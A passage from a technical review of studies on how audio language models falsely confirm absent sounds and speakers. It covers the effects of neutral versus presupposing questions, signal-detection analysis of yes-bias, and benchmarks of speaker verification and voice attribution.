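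The instructions told the models to find speech that the software had missed, which may have encouraged them to report some. A better test would use only the sessions in which the annotators found no leftover speech by the clinician (nine of the 48) or by the patient (five). Apart from the short responses, anything a model flagged for that speaker would be a false confirmation, but Colonel and colleagues report only totals for all 48 sessions.

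## Experiments on how the question is worded

The tests with absent speakers asked about each recording in only one way, so they cannot measure the effect of wording. Several experiments with other sounds varied the wording for the same recording, asking about a dog, a siren or a seagull that it did not contain. Rewording a neutral question usually changes the rate of false alarms by less than 20 percentage points. A question that presupposes the missing sound often raises the rate at which models accept it by 50 points or more.

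### Neutral questions in different words

Two models besides SALMONN-7B had a strong bias towards "yes" in the 2024 test by Kuan and colleagues. On the same questions, SALMONN-13B answered "yes" 85% of the time and Qwen-Audio-Chat 79%, although half of the sounds asked about were absent. A fourth model, LTU-AS, answered "yes" 53% of the time, but its accuracy was no better than guessing. When the absent sounds were ones that often accompany the sounds in the clip, Qwen-Audio-Chat's share of "yes" answers rose to 88%.

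Three of the four models described the clips about as well as a specialized captioning program, so poor sound recognition was not the main cause of the bias toward answering "yes". The language model alone doesn't obviously explain the bias either, since ChatGPT answered "yes" to only 30% of the questions when Kuan and colleagues gave it a written caption of the clip instead of the sound.

Text-only models can be biased toward "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five of them questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as a yes-or-no question. In English, every model chose the option equivalent to "no" 31% to 203% more often in the yes-or-no format. Most also said "no" more often when the question was "Do you disagree ...?", where "no" means agreement. The "yes" bias of the 2024 audio models may therefore have come from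 their audio training, although Braun tested different models on a very different task.

*The Sound of Absence* (2026) hints at how audio training could lead models to confirm speakers who are not in the recording. It examined embedding models, which match recordings to captions and do not answer questions. On clips from AudioCaps, a large collection of captioned everyday sounds, the models chose the right description of the sounds present 67% to 85% of the time. They scored close to zero when the right answer depended on a negated sound, because they treated any sound a caption mentioned as present. Captions mostly list what a recording contains, so training on them provides few examples of absence.

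Newer models do much better on neutral questions. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs*, Lee, Jung and Lee (2026) asked each of four models more than 500,000 yes-or-no questions about 71,174 AudioCaps clips. The researchers used 12 wordings, combining four ways of asking with three ways of demanding a one-word answer. Audio Flamingo 3 was the most sensitive to wording, with a hit rate that ranged from 75.8% to 94.2% and a false-alarm rate that ranged from 3.4% to 21.0%.

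Wordings that produced more hits generally produced more false alarms too. For two of the models, one wording gave the highest hit and false-alarm rates and another gave the lowest, so how well the model separated present from absent sounds (d′) and how readily it answered "yes" (c, where lower means more readily) can be calculated for those wordings.

| Model | Question | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
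|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | "Is there any occurrence of ...?" | 86.4% | 5.6% | 2.69 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-Omni | "Can you hear a sound of ...?" | 91.8% | 11.5% | 2.59 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | "Is there any occurrence of ...?" | 79.3% | 3.9% | 2.58 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | "In this audio, is there any ...?" | 90.9% | 11.2% | 2.55 | −0.06 |

In both models, d′ hardly changes while c falls, which means the wording makes them readier to say "yes" but has little effect on how well they can tell whether a speaker is present. All 12 wordings are neutral, so small differences in phrasing can double or triple the false alarms even when the question doesn't hint at what the user believes.

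The values of c are also close to zero, so these models have no strong yes-bias on this test. But the test was easy in one respect, because Lee and colleagues excluded the 30% of sound descriptions most similar to any sound in the clip. They did this to avoid marking defensible answers as wrong. If a man was talking, for example, they did not want to ask about a person chattering. The filter probably also removed many questions about whether a woman was speaking when the recording contained only a man.

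The models did worse on clips with more sounds. The hit rate was about 29 points lower on clips with five sounds than on clips with one, and the false-alarm rate was about 8 points higher. Fewer hits and more false alarms mean that the models separated present from absent sounds less well. Lee and colleagues interpret the change partly as a stronger bias towards "yes", but such a bias would have raised both rates. Even so, identifying the sounds that were present did little to stop the models from reporting absent ones. On clips where a model had identified at least three quarters of the sounds present, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.3 points lower than usual.

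### How much a different cut-off would repair

If false alarms come only from a model's readiness to say "yes", raising the score it needs to answer "yes" should remove them. Zhang, Li and Du (2026) tested this on eight models in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, calculating the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They mixed two or three short sounds and asked whether one of them was present. They then removed each sound in turn, repeated the question and compared the scores.

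The models correctly answered "yes" to the full mixture 18,911 times. In 30.8% of those cases, they gave at least one wrong answer after a sound was removed. That 30.8% consists of 24.5% where a single cut-off on the score would have given the right answer for every version of the mixture, and 6.3% where no cut-off would have worked because the score was at least as high without the sound as in some version that contained it.

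In one of these failures, Qwen3-Omni's score for "door creaking" was 3.63 for a mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, 2.87 for the footsteps alone and 0.88 for the door alone. The footsteps counted as stronger evidence of a creaking door than the sound of the door itself. A similar confusion between voices would make Dan's speech count as evidence that Bob was in the meeting.

About four fifths of the failures in this experiment therefore came from readiness to say "yes", and the rest came from confusion between sounds. The suitable cut-off for answering "yes" varied between mixtures, so no single setting would fix all the errors caused by readiness to say "yes". Confusion between sounds rose from 4.9% to 8.4% on a matched set of questions when the other sounds were louder. In a separate check with sounds that were in none of the mixtures, Zhang and colleagues found a false-alarm rate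 of 23.6%.

### Questions that presuppose the missing sound

*Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral questions about missing sounds with questions that presuppose the same sounds are present. Its benchmark, AHA-Eval, has 6,500 items based on recordings of everyday sounds and music. For each recording, Gemini 3 Pro proposed four absent sounds. Two were plausible in the scene, such as a dog barking outdoors, and two were random, such as beeping in a nature recording.

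Each missing sound appears in an explicit question, such as "Is a dog barking present in the audio?", and an implicit one, such as "How many times does a cow moo in the recording?" In this report's terms, the explicit question is neutral and the implicit one is presupposing. In one example, the recording had ocean waves but no birds. Gemini 3 Pro correctly said that no seagulls were audible, but described them when asked how far away they seemed to be.

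The table shows how often each model accepted the missing sound as real when the recording was unaltered and only the question mentioned it.

| Model | Random sound, neutral | Random sound, presupposing | Plausible sound, neutral | Plausible sound, presupposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.68% | 79.97% | 80.14% | 77.63% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.58% | 68.74% | 28.32% | 79.19% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.63% | 76.25% | 21.35% | 85.99% |
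| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.90% | 87.05% | 15.63% | 89.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.88% | 59.67% | 22.02% | 71.07% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 24.35% | 84.37% | 64.34% | 90.67% |

Averaged over the six models, acceptance rises from 26% to 76% when the question presupposes a random sound instead of asking about it neutrally. Using a plausible sound instead of a random one has a smaller effect, raising acceptance by about 13 points for neutral questions and 6 for presupposing ones.

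Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer treated the missing sound as present. It agreed with people on 92.4% of a sample of 200 answers. An error rate of about 8% cannot explain differences of 50 points, but it makes very low figures, such as Audio Flamingo 3's 1.90%, uncertain.

Both questions concern the same missing sounds, so the table gives a minimum for how often a model contradicted itself. Audio Flamingo 3 accepted 87.05% of the random sounds under the presupposing question and at most 1.90% under the neutral one. So for at least 85% of these sounds, the model answered as if the sound were there when the question assumed it was, but did not confirm it when asked directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the minimum is about 49%. This is the pattern to expect if a model can tell that the sound is missing but doesn't check before answering.

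AHA-Eval has no matching questions about sounds that are present, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on its neutral questions. Audio Flamingo 3's low rate could therefore reflect a general tendency to answer "no". Lee and colleagues' results make that unlikely, since the same model confirmed at least 75.8% of the sounds that were present in their AudioCaps clips.

A yes-bias cannot explain the answers to open questions like these. However, the neutral questions invite a one-word answer, while the others ask how, when, where or why, so the comparison mixes the effect of the presupposition with any effect of asking an open question. A fairer comparison would include yes-or-no questions that presuppose the sound, such as "Does the cow moo more than twice?"

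### When a recorded voice mentions the sound

In another set of items, Seth and colleagues left a sound out of the recording but added a synthetic voice that talked about it, for example "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance." They then asked the model either to describe everything it heard or to answer a question that presupposed that the sound was present.

| Model | Random sound, description | Random sound, presupposing | Plausible sound, description | Plausible sound, presupposing |
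|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 10.52% | 96.49% | 10.47% | 93.22% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.87% | 59.59% | 94.57% | 96.71% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.69% | 91.71% | 47.87% | 95.72% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 58.50% | 98.66% | 58.24% | 99.19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.19% | 67.01% | 38.82% | 79.65% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 74.43% | 64.74% | 96.32% | 95.93% |

These figures come from the results table in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*. The paper's main text gives 53.40% and 67.05% for Audio Flamingo 3's descriptions. Its abstract gives a rate of 95.35% for the same model, but that figure is not in the table.

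Presupposing questions increased acceptance in 20 of the 24 comparisons in the two tables, although Seth and colleagues write that the increase was consistent. In the unaltered recordings, R1-AQA accepted slightly fewer plausible sounds under the presupposing question. With the added voice, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted slightly fewer random sounds, and GPT 4 Audio accepted slightly fewer sounds of both kinds. In all four cases, the model already accepted more than two thirds of the missing sounds without a presupposing question.

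In the tests with the voice, a request for a description replaced the yes-or-no question, so comparing the two tables does not isolate the effect of the voice. R1-AQA accepted 10.52% of random sounds when describing the recording with the voice, but 71.68% when answering the neutral question without it. The presupposing questions are comparable, and on those the voice raised acceptance for most models but lowered it for Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT 4 Audio when the sound was random.

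This condition resembles an ordinary meeting more than the others do. People often talk about absent colleagues, and Carol might say "I think that was Bob" about a noise in the corridor. A model that treats her remark as proof would confirm hearing Bob for a reason unrelated to how the user worded the question. Seth and colleagues tested only sounds, so how often this happens with speakers is unknown.

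### Attention and confidence

Seth and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Qwen2.5-Omni. As a model writes each token, it assigns a weight, called attention, to every earlier token, including those that represent the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni gave more attention to the audio when answering neutral questions than when answering presupposing ones. The researchers conclude that presupposing questions make the model focus less on the recording.

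This result is consistent with the model skipping the check, but doesn't prove that it does. The measurement covers one model, and the questions differ in form as well as in what they presuppose. Giving a count or explaining a sound may require different information from answering "yes" or "no".

Invented sounds do not always come with low attention to the audio. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked Audio Flamingo 3 to describe 495 clips and compared the real sounds in its descriptions with the invented ones. The model's total attention to the audio was about the same for both, although it could fall on different moments of the recording. The prompt, "Describe this audio", did not presuppose any particular sound, so the result limits how widely Seth and colleagues' explanation applies but does not contradict their measurement.

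In the second analysis, which covered false "yes" answers, Seth and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni said "yes" with high confidence for 76.3% of plausible sounds and 23.7% of random ones. These figures add up to 100%, so they are more likely shares of all the high-confidence false answers than separate rates for each type of sound. If so, plausible sounds produced about three times as many of these answers as random sounds. Their higher error rate explains only part of this difference. Under neutral questions, the model accepted 28.32% of plausible sounds and 23.58% of random ones, so plausible sounds would make up only about 55% of the high-confidence errors if confidence did not depend on plausibility.

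### False premises in newer models

*MISHAP-Bench*, whose overall results appear in the previous section, includes a category called Absent Premise, in which questions presuppose something that is not in the clip. In another category, False Negation, questions deny something that is in the clip. For instance, one question assumes that a speaker never mentions William, although he does. The table shows how often a model's answers in each category made a claim that the recording did not support.

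| Model | Absent Premise | False Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 48.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.6% | 44.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 51.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.6% | 39.3% |
| Covo-Audio | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 70.1% | 54.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 73.8% | 44.3% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 83.7% | 47.6% |
| MiMo-Audio | 90.9% | 50.6% |

Even the best model failed on about a third of the absent premises. These rates are not directly comparable with those from AHA-Eval, because Soi and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in an answer, even one unrelated to the premise. Their automatic judge matched human judgments on 90.1% of answers.

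The errors on False Negation are evidence against a simple preference for confirming sounds. A model that tended to report whatever the user mentioned should have answered that William was named. Many models made errors when the question implied absence, which suggests that they follow the premise whether it implies that a sound is present or absent. Most made errors less often than with Absent Premise, so a tendency to affirm may add to the effect.

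MiMo-Audio failed on more of the absent premises than any other model, but a general bias towards "yes" is unlikely to be the reason. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it answered "yes" to only 46.3% of the questions about sounds that were present, the lowest share of the eight models.

### Which premises models accept

Many kinds of words can introduce a presupposition into a question, and some might mislead models more than others. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) compared seven of these kinds in German questions put to three text-only models. Every question falsely presupposed that a politician had been at another party's conference. One asked whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke at the Christian Democrats' conference.

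GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 9.96% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 50.03% and Mistral-7B in 91.51%. Many of the other answers were too vague to classify, and Llama clearly rejected only 15.55% of the premises. All the questions could be answered "yes" or "no", so models accept false premises in yes-or-no questions too. An answer could begin with "no" and still accept the premise. In one case, Llama answered that the audience had not applauded a politician's magic show, without correcting the false premise that the show had taken place.

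The grammatical form made little consistent difference. GPT-4o accepted false premises most often after verbs such as "resent" and "regret", which presuppose that something happened (13.79%), and least often with quantifiers (4.23%). Llama accepted them most often with a group of German particles (67.36%) and least often with clauses of time (43.52%), like "when he interrupts" in the question about Bob. GPT-4o's rate for clauses of time was near the middle, at 9.79%. In a fuller statistical analysis, the kind of expression had no significant effect of its own on whether either model accepted the premise.

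The plausibility of the premise mattered more than its phrasing. GPT-4o accepted 18.13% of the premises when the politician's activity was ordinary, such as giving a speech, and 1.87% when it was unlikely, such as karaoke. Llama's rates were 57.50% and 42.62%. This suggests that, for a meeting recording, the exact phrasing of a presupposing question may matter less than whether the person it names could have been there. If so, a question about a regular member of the team would be more likely to draw a false confirmation than one about a stranger.

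In Loftus's experiment, people were more likely to report a broken headlight when the question said "the" instead of "a". Kuan and colleagues' results do not show the same effect in audio models. One of their five wordings, "Have you noticed the sound of [object]?", seems to take the sound for granted more than "Is there a sound of [object]?" does. Yet with that wording, all the models did notably well at denying missing sounds. But "the sound of a dog" can also mean the kind of sound dogs make, so "the" may presuppose very little here.

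A false premise can be much harder to reject when it resembles something real. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) showed this with pictures in *PVFH-Bench*. For each of 258 images, they chose an absent object that looked like one in the picture, such as a magazine where there was a newspaper. They tested ten models that answer questions about images, five of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

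| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the real object in the image? | 97.36% |
| Is the look-alike in the image? | 77.78% |
| Question presupposing a random absent object | 72.76% |
| Question presupposing the look-alike | 43.51% |

The models usually answered no when asked directly whether the look-alike was present, but more often than not they answered as if it were there when the question assumed it was. No published experiment repeats this design with sound. AHA-Eval's plausible sounds fit the scene but need not resemble anything in the recording. Two colleagues' voices, however, may be as alike as a newspaper and a magazine, so a question that assumes Bob spoke could be especially misleading when Dan sounds like him.

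A further study of images, *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), suggests that training a model only on questions about objects that are present teaches it to accept a question's premise. In the printed examples, models trained this way described a bicycle where there was only a scooter, while a model trained to describe images pointed out the mistake. The examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues likewise suspected that a lack of explicit negative examples encourages audio models to invent speech. If they are right, training only on questions about speakers who are present would have the same effect.

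### From missing sounds to absent speakers

Models probably fail to check premises about voices as well as those about dogs and seagulls. They use the same encoder and language model for voices as for other sounds, and the previous section described models inventing words for speakers who did not exist. *DEAF* (2026) also provides direct evidence that text can override what a model hears about a speaker. It gave models false statements such as "The speaker is an elderly woman". Audio Flamingo 3's score for relying on the voice was 44.6 when the misleading cue was in the spoken words, but only 15.0 when it was in the prompt. SALMONN's fell from 39.6 to 13.6. These tests concerned the age and sex of people who did speak, so they don't measure how often models confirm hearing an absent speaker.

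These rates may not apply to questions about who spoke. Soi and colleagues found that models gave fewer unsupported answers to questions about the content of speech than to questions about other sounds or music. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rate across all three types of false premise about the recording was 9.5% for speech, 62.6% for other sounds and 73.6% for music. However, a model can answer a question about the content of speech, such as whether somebody mentioned William, from the words alone. A question about whether a woman spoke may be more like the questions about other sounds.

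Wrong answers about named people are harder to interpret than wrong answers about sounds. A model can learn in training what a dog sounds like, and on AHA-Eval's neutral questions several models could usually tell when a particular sound was missing. Their wrong answers to the presupposing questions therefore look like a failure to use what they had heard. Without a reference recording of Bob's voice, a model has nothing to compare the voices in a meeting with, so it may have no evidence about Bob to ignore. Even with a reference, its wrong answers can be interpreted the same way only if it can tell Bob's voice from Dan's.

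## Tests of whether the models can tell voices apart

Most untrained audio language models cannot reliably tell Bob's voice from Dan's, even when they have a sample of each. Yet several of them can tell a man from a woman more than nine times out of ten. Weak voice recognition therefore explains false confirmations of a named person much better than it explains false confirmations of "a woman" or "a man".

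### Do two clips come from one person?

Speaker verification means deciding whether the same person speaks in two recordings. A model that has a reference sample of Bob's voice faces a similar task when a user asks "Is Bob in this clip?", because it has to compare that sample with each voice in the clip.

A verification system gives each pair of clips a score and accepts the pairs above a threshold. Its equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it accepts pairs from different people as often as it rejects pairs from the same person. This rate is 0% for a perfect system and 50% for guessing. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* reports a rate of 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN, a small network built for this task, on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard list of pairs from celebrity interviews.

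Researchers find this threshold after collecting the scores, so a general readiness to answer "yes" does not affect the result. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, the equal error rate (EER) converts directly into d′:

d′ = −2 × z(EER)

Li and colleagues calculated the rate for three untrained models from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In the hard list, VoxCeleb1-H, both people in every pair are the same sex.

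| Model | List | Equal error rate | "Yes" to same-speaker pairs | "Yes" to different-speaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Original | 32.03% | 60.99% | 27.45% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Original | 33.39% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi-Audio | Original | 62.26% | 43.44% | 67.06% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Hard | 44.70% | 55.62% | 45.04% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Hard | 45.98% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi-Audio | Hard | 57.17% | 41.78% | 56.08% |

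The two Qwen models are about equally bad at telling voices apart, with a d′ of about 0.9 on the original list, compared with 4.7 for ECAPA-TDNN. But being bad at this doesn't alone make a model say "yes", since at the default threshold Qwen2.5-Omni answers "yes, same speaker" to only 44% of the pairs, while Qwen2-Audio does so for all of them.

Kimi-Audio's rate is above 50%, which is worse than chance. Its scores tended to be higher for different speakers than for the same speaker.

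GPT-4o-audio did better than any of these. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 and found that GPT-4o-audio had an equal error rate of 22.62% on the original list and 38.91% on the hard one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.13% on the original list, but the method may understate its ability. The models had to describe each speaker's gender, accent and manner of speaking, then judge from those descriptions, and two people can easily fit the same description. The models also used at most 16 different ratings, which makes the scale coarse.

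### How the clips are presented

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, presented pairs of clips in four ways: separately, joined end to end, joined with a second of silence between them, or played on top of each other. They asked how many speakers there were in the joined clips, and whether the speakers were the same or different in the others.

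The pairs came from three datasets and were chosen to be difficult. For example, some same-speaker pairs had more than ten years between the recordings, and some different-speaker pairs had two speakers of the same gender. Half of the pairs in each condition were same-speaker pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The table pools the conditions within each dataset.

| Model and presentation | VoxCeleb1 | 3D-Speaker | CN-Celeb |
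|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, separate | 62.5% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| Kimi-Audio, joined | 63.9% | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Kimi-Audio, joined with silence | 67.3% | 53.2% | 59.7% |
| Kimi-Audio, overlaid | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Step-Audio 2, separate | 52.1% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Step-Audio 2, joined | 63.6% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| Step-Audio 2, joined with silence | 60.5% | 57.0% | 63.2% |
| Step-Audio 2, overlaid | 50.0% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

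Qwen2-Audio, the third model, did not exceed 58.1% on any dataset. All three models did worst on 3D-Speaker, which tested changes of device, distance from the microphone and dialect. These are ordinary differences between a reference recording of Bob and a recording of a meeting he might have attended.

In Ren and colleagues' results, joining the clips without silence did better than joining them with silence in 20 of the 33 comparisons and worse in 11. These results do not support their statement that adding silence worked best in most cases. Joining the clips, with or without silence, usually beat supplying them separately, but the question changed too, so the benefit may come from asking how many speakers there are.

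Kimi-Audio's results suggest that accuracy depends a good deal on the question asked. Ren and colleagues put a second of silence between VoxCeleb clips and asked how many people spoke, and the model was right 67.3% of the time. Li and colleagues also inserted a second of silence, but asked whether the speaker was the same, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and the model was right only 38.19% of the time on the original list. Li and colleagues used different pairs and cut each clip to six seconds, which may explain part of the gap.

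Kimi-Audio was also less accurate on shorter recordings. With silence between the clips, it scored 73.6% on CN-Celeb recordings longer than six seconds and 53.7% on those shorter than two seconds. An interruption in a meeting may well last less than two seconds, so it is especially hard to tell who interrupted from the voice.

Kimi-Audio is much better at checking words than at comparing voices. On pairs from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, it correctly judged whether a clip matched a given text 89.61% of the time, but whether two clips had the same speaker only 62.09% of the time.

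### Training a model to compare voices

Training greatly improves these results, so the architecture does not prevent a model from telling voices apart. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on nine million pairs, which raised its accuracy on the shortest CN-Celeb clips from 53.7% to 80.9%. The ECAPA-TDNN network scored 78.8% on those clips but remained more accurate on longer ones.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a two-stage method for training Qwen2.5-Omni. They left the original weights unchanged and trained small added sets of weights, a technique called LoRA. In the first stage, they taught the audio encoder to identify which of 5,994 people was speaking, using a temporary classifier trained on the average and spread of the encoder's vectors over each clip. In the second stage, they removed the classifier, froze the encoder and trained the language model to answer "Yes"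 or "No" for 200,000 pairs of clips, half of them from the same speaker.

For comparison, they trained another copy on those pairs in a single stage, adjusting the encoder and the language model together.

| Qwen2.5-Omni | Equal error rate, original list | Equal error rate, hard list | "Yes" to different speakers, hard list | Equal error rate, CN-Celeb | "Yes" to different speakers, CN-Celeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
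| Untrained | 32.03% | 44.70% | 45.04% | 31.93% | 10.00% |
| One stage | 7.01% | 19.31% | 47.23% | 16.49% | 50.34% |
| Two stages | 4.37% | 9.43% | 24.58% | 16.74% | 65.44% |

On the hard list, accuracy on different-speaker pairs was 54.96% for the untrained model, 52.77% after one-stage training and 75.42% after two-stage training. One-stage training made the model much better at separating voices but no better at rejecting a wrong one, because it also made the model more likely to answer "same speaker". Some of this bias remained after two-stage training. At the default threshold, the model still accepted 24.58% of the wrong voices but rejected only 2.54% of the same-speaker pairs. A stricter threshold would have made both error rates 9.43%.

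Two-stage training lost its advantage on CN-Celeb, a set of Chinese recordings. Both forms of training roughly halved the equal error rate but raised the share of wrong voices the model accepted from 10% to 50% in one case and 65% in the other. A model can therefore get better at telling voices apart and still falsely confirm more speakers.

Some of the difficulty lies in the language model rather than the encoder, because a language model needs training to use even good information about a voice. *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* fed voice vectors from a dedicated speaker-recognition network into an unmodified language model through a small trained layer. Comparing the vectors directly gave an equal error rate of 0.80%, but having the language model compare them gave 12.08%. The rate was 8.80% when the model compared a reference voice with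 ten clips from a simulated conversation between two people. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* found that, in a similar system, also training the language model reduced the rate from 5.48% to 1.87%.

### Recognizing a woman without recognizing Alice

The models that fail at verification can often identify broader features of a voice. In the descriptions they gave before rating each pair, Qwen2.5-Omni named the speaker's gender correctly 97.98% of the time, GPT-4o-audio 97.32% and Gemini 3 Flash 92.16%. Recognizing gender probably helped GPT-4o-audio on the original verification list, where some pairs consist of a man and a woman, and would explain why it did so much worse on the hard list.

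In *SpeakerCard-1M*, Peng, Plchot and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with written descriptions of celebrities' voices. They played a recording to eight audio language models and asked which of two descriptions fitted. In some trials, the wrong description differed from the correct one in a single trait, such as gender or pitch. In the near-miss trials, the wrong description was of another person with the same gender, age group and accent but a different pitch or tone of voice. Guessing would score 50%.

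| Model | Wrong gender | Wrong pitch | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.76% | 69.59% | 55.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.73% | 74.74% | 53.41% |
| MiMo-Audio | 97.45% | 70.27% | 51.90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.41% | 76.99% | 51.72% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 94.59% | 55.26% | 50.05% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.97% | 49.20% | 49.77% |
| GPT audio mini | 87.50% | 70.26% | 49.32% |
| Kimi-Audio | 94.90% | 65.07% | 48.58% |

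Every model was close to chance on the near misses, including those that almost never chose a description with the wrong gender. Most could distinguish large differences in pitch. They got 82% to 94% right when the false description was three steps away on a five-step scale, but were near chance when it was one step away. Two colleagues of the same sex and similar age may differ by only one step.

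Software measured the traits and a language model wrote the descriptions, so some near-miss descriptions may have fit the recording as well as the correct one. But a system that Peng and colleagues trained for the task chose correctly 72.53% of the time, which shows that the descriptions contained usable information. The result also helps explain why the written descriptions in *PALM-Bench* barely helped models recognize Amy.

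### When the words override the voice

The strongest recent models are much better at recognizing voices. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on recordings with about four speakers each. One task gave the models a reference voice and asked in which of five time ranges that person was present or absent. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 93.2% right, Gemini 3 Flash 81.4%, and GPT-4o-audio 28.3%. The best open model that the researchers had not trained themselves scored 39.2%, and guessing would score 20%.

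A model may still ignore a voice that it can recognize. For another set of questions, the researchers made a second version of each clip, with one remark spoken in a different speaker's voice. The words stayed the same, but the correct answer changed. When asked to find two remarks by the same person, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 96.2% of the original clips, but it was right about both versions of a clip only 47.6% of the time. This means it was right about at most 51.4% of the altered clips. Synthetic speech may have made those clips harder, although human annotators had checked that the new voice matched the intended speaker.

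In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between comparing voices and noticing a change. They gave 12 models a reference clip and five remarks supposedly from the same person. When they removed one remark and asked which of three candidates best matched the speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 81.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.6% and Qwen3-Omni 60.4%. The other nine scored between 36% and 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

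The models did worse when asked whether all five remarks came from one person. In some dialogues, the researchers converted one remark to a voice of the opposite gender. They first played only the target speaker's remarks, then repeated the test with the other people's lines supplied as text. The table shows how often the models reported an inconsistency.

| Model | Unaltered, sound only | Gender switch, sound only | Unaltered, with text | Gender switch, with text |
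|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% | 71.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.6% | 45.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Omnivinci | 18.4% | 46.1% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.9% | 29.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 59.2% | 70.3% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 27.1% | 32.8% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

Without the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a problem far more often in dialogues with a gender switch than in unaltered ones. With the text, it reported a problem less often in the switched dialogues than in the unaltered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 12 models when given the text, but it reported a problem only 8.6 percentage points more often in switched dialogues than in unaltered ones. The added text therefore removed nearly all of the models' ability to notice even a change from a man to a woman.

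The researchers attribute this to the text, which reads as a coherent conversation and so makes the remarks seem to belong together. An application that gives a model both the transcript and the audio of a meeting could have the same problem.

Removing the reference clip also made many models more likely to report that everything was consistent. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B flagged 72.3% of the gender switches with the clip but only 2.8% without it. With the clip, however, it also flagged 68% of the unaltered dialogues, so its higher score mostly reflected a general tendency to report problems.

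### Giving one person's words to another

When a model wrongly confirms that Bob spoke, it may have invented the remark or credited Bob with something Dan said. *MSU-Bench* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these errors with 2,300 multiple-choice questions about conversations. The wrong options include information from another speaker, a plausible invention, and "unknown".

Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the nine models, chose the wrong speaker about four times as often as it chose an invented answer when asked to identify speakers. On questions that required reasoning about the dialogue, it chose the wrong speaker about six times as often. Choosing the wrong speaker was also MiMo-Audio's most common error, while Qwen3-Omni's was choosing "unknown". The published rates do not add up to the models' total errors, so only their relative sizes are informative.

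If this pattern holds for absent speakers, a capable model that wrongly reports what Bob said will usually be repeating another speaker's remark. *MSU-Bench* cannot confirm this, because the recording contains the answer to every question, so "unknown" is always wrong. A model that has learned to avoid "unknown" would do well on the benchmark but badly on questions about Bob, who is not in the recording.

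### How much weak recognition can explain

Whether weak voice recognition can explain most false confirmations of a named person depends on the model. On the hard verification list, the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 45% of wrong voices. If it compared Bob's reference voice with those of three colleagues of the same sex, and its errors were independent, it would find at least one false match in 83% of meetings (1 − 0.55³). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and a model may not compare voices one by one, but recognition this weak is clearly enough to produce most false confirmations in such a model.

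A model's ability to tell voices apart does not determine how many wrong voices it will accept. One untrained model had almost the same equal error rate on CN-Celeb as on VoxCeleb1-O, but accepted only 10% of wrong voices on CN-Celeb. Separate results for each grade of *PALM-Bench*'s similar-voice items would help to distinguish the effect of this ability from that of a general tendency to accept voices.

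Weak voice recognition explains much less of the false confirmation by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually located a reference voice correctly. It does not explain false confirmation by any model when the user supplies no reference voice or other clue, because better hearing would not help.

When most of these models are asked about a man or woman who is not in the recording, confusing male and female voices can explain only a small share of their errors. GPT-4o-audio named a speaker's gender correctly 97.32% of the time, but Zhao and colleagues found that it was right only 3.51% of the time when asked what an absent man or woman had said. Some of those failures were refusals. Confusing voices could explain more of Qwen2-Audio's errors, because it was close to chance at matching a voice to a description of the right gender.

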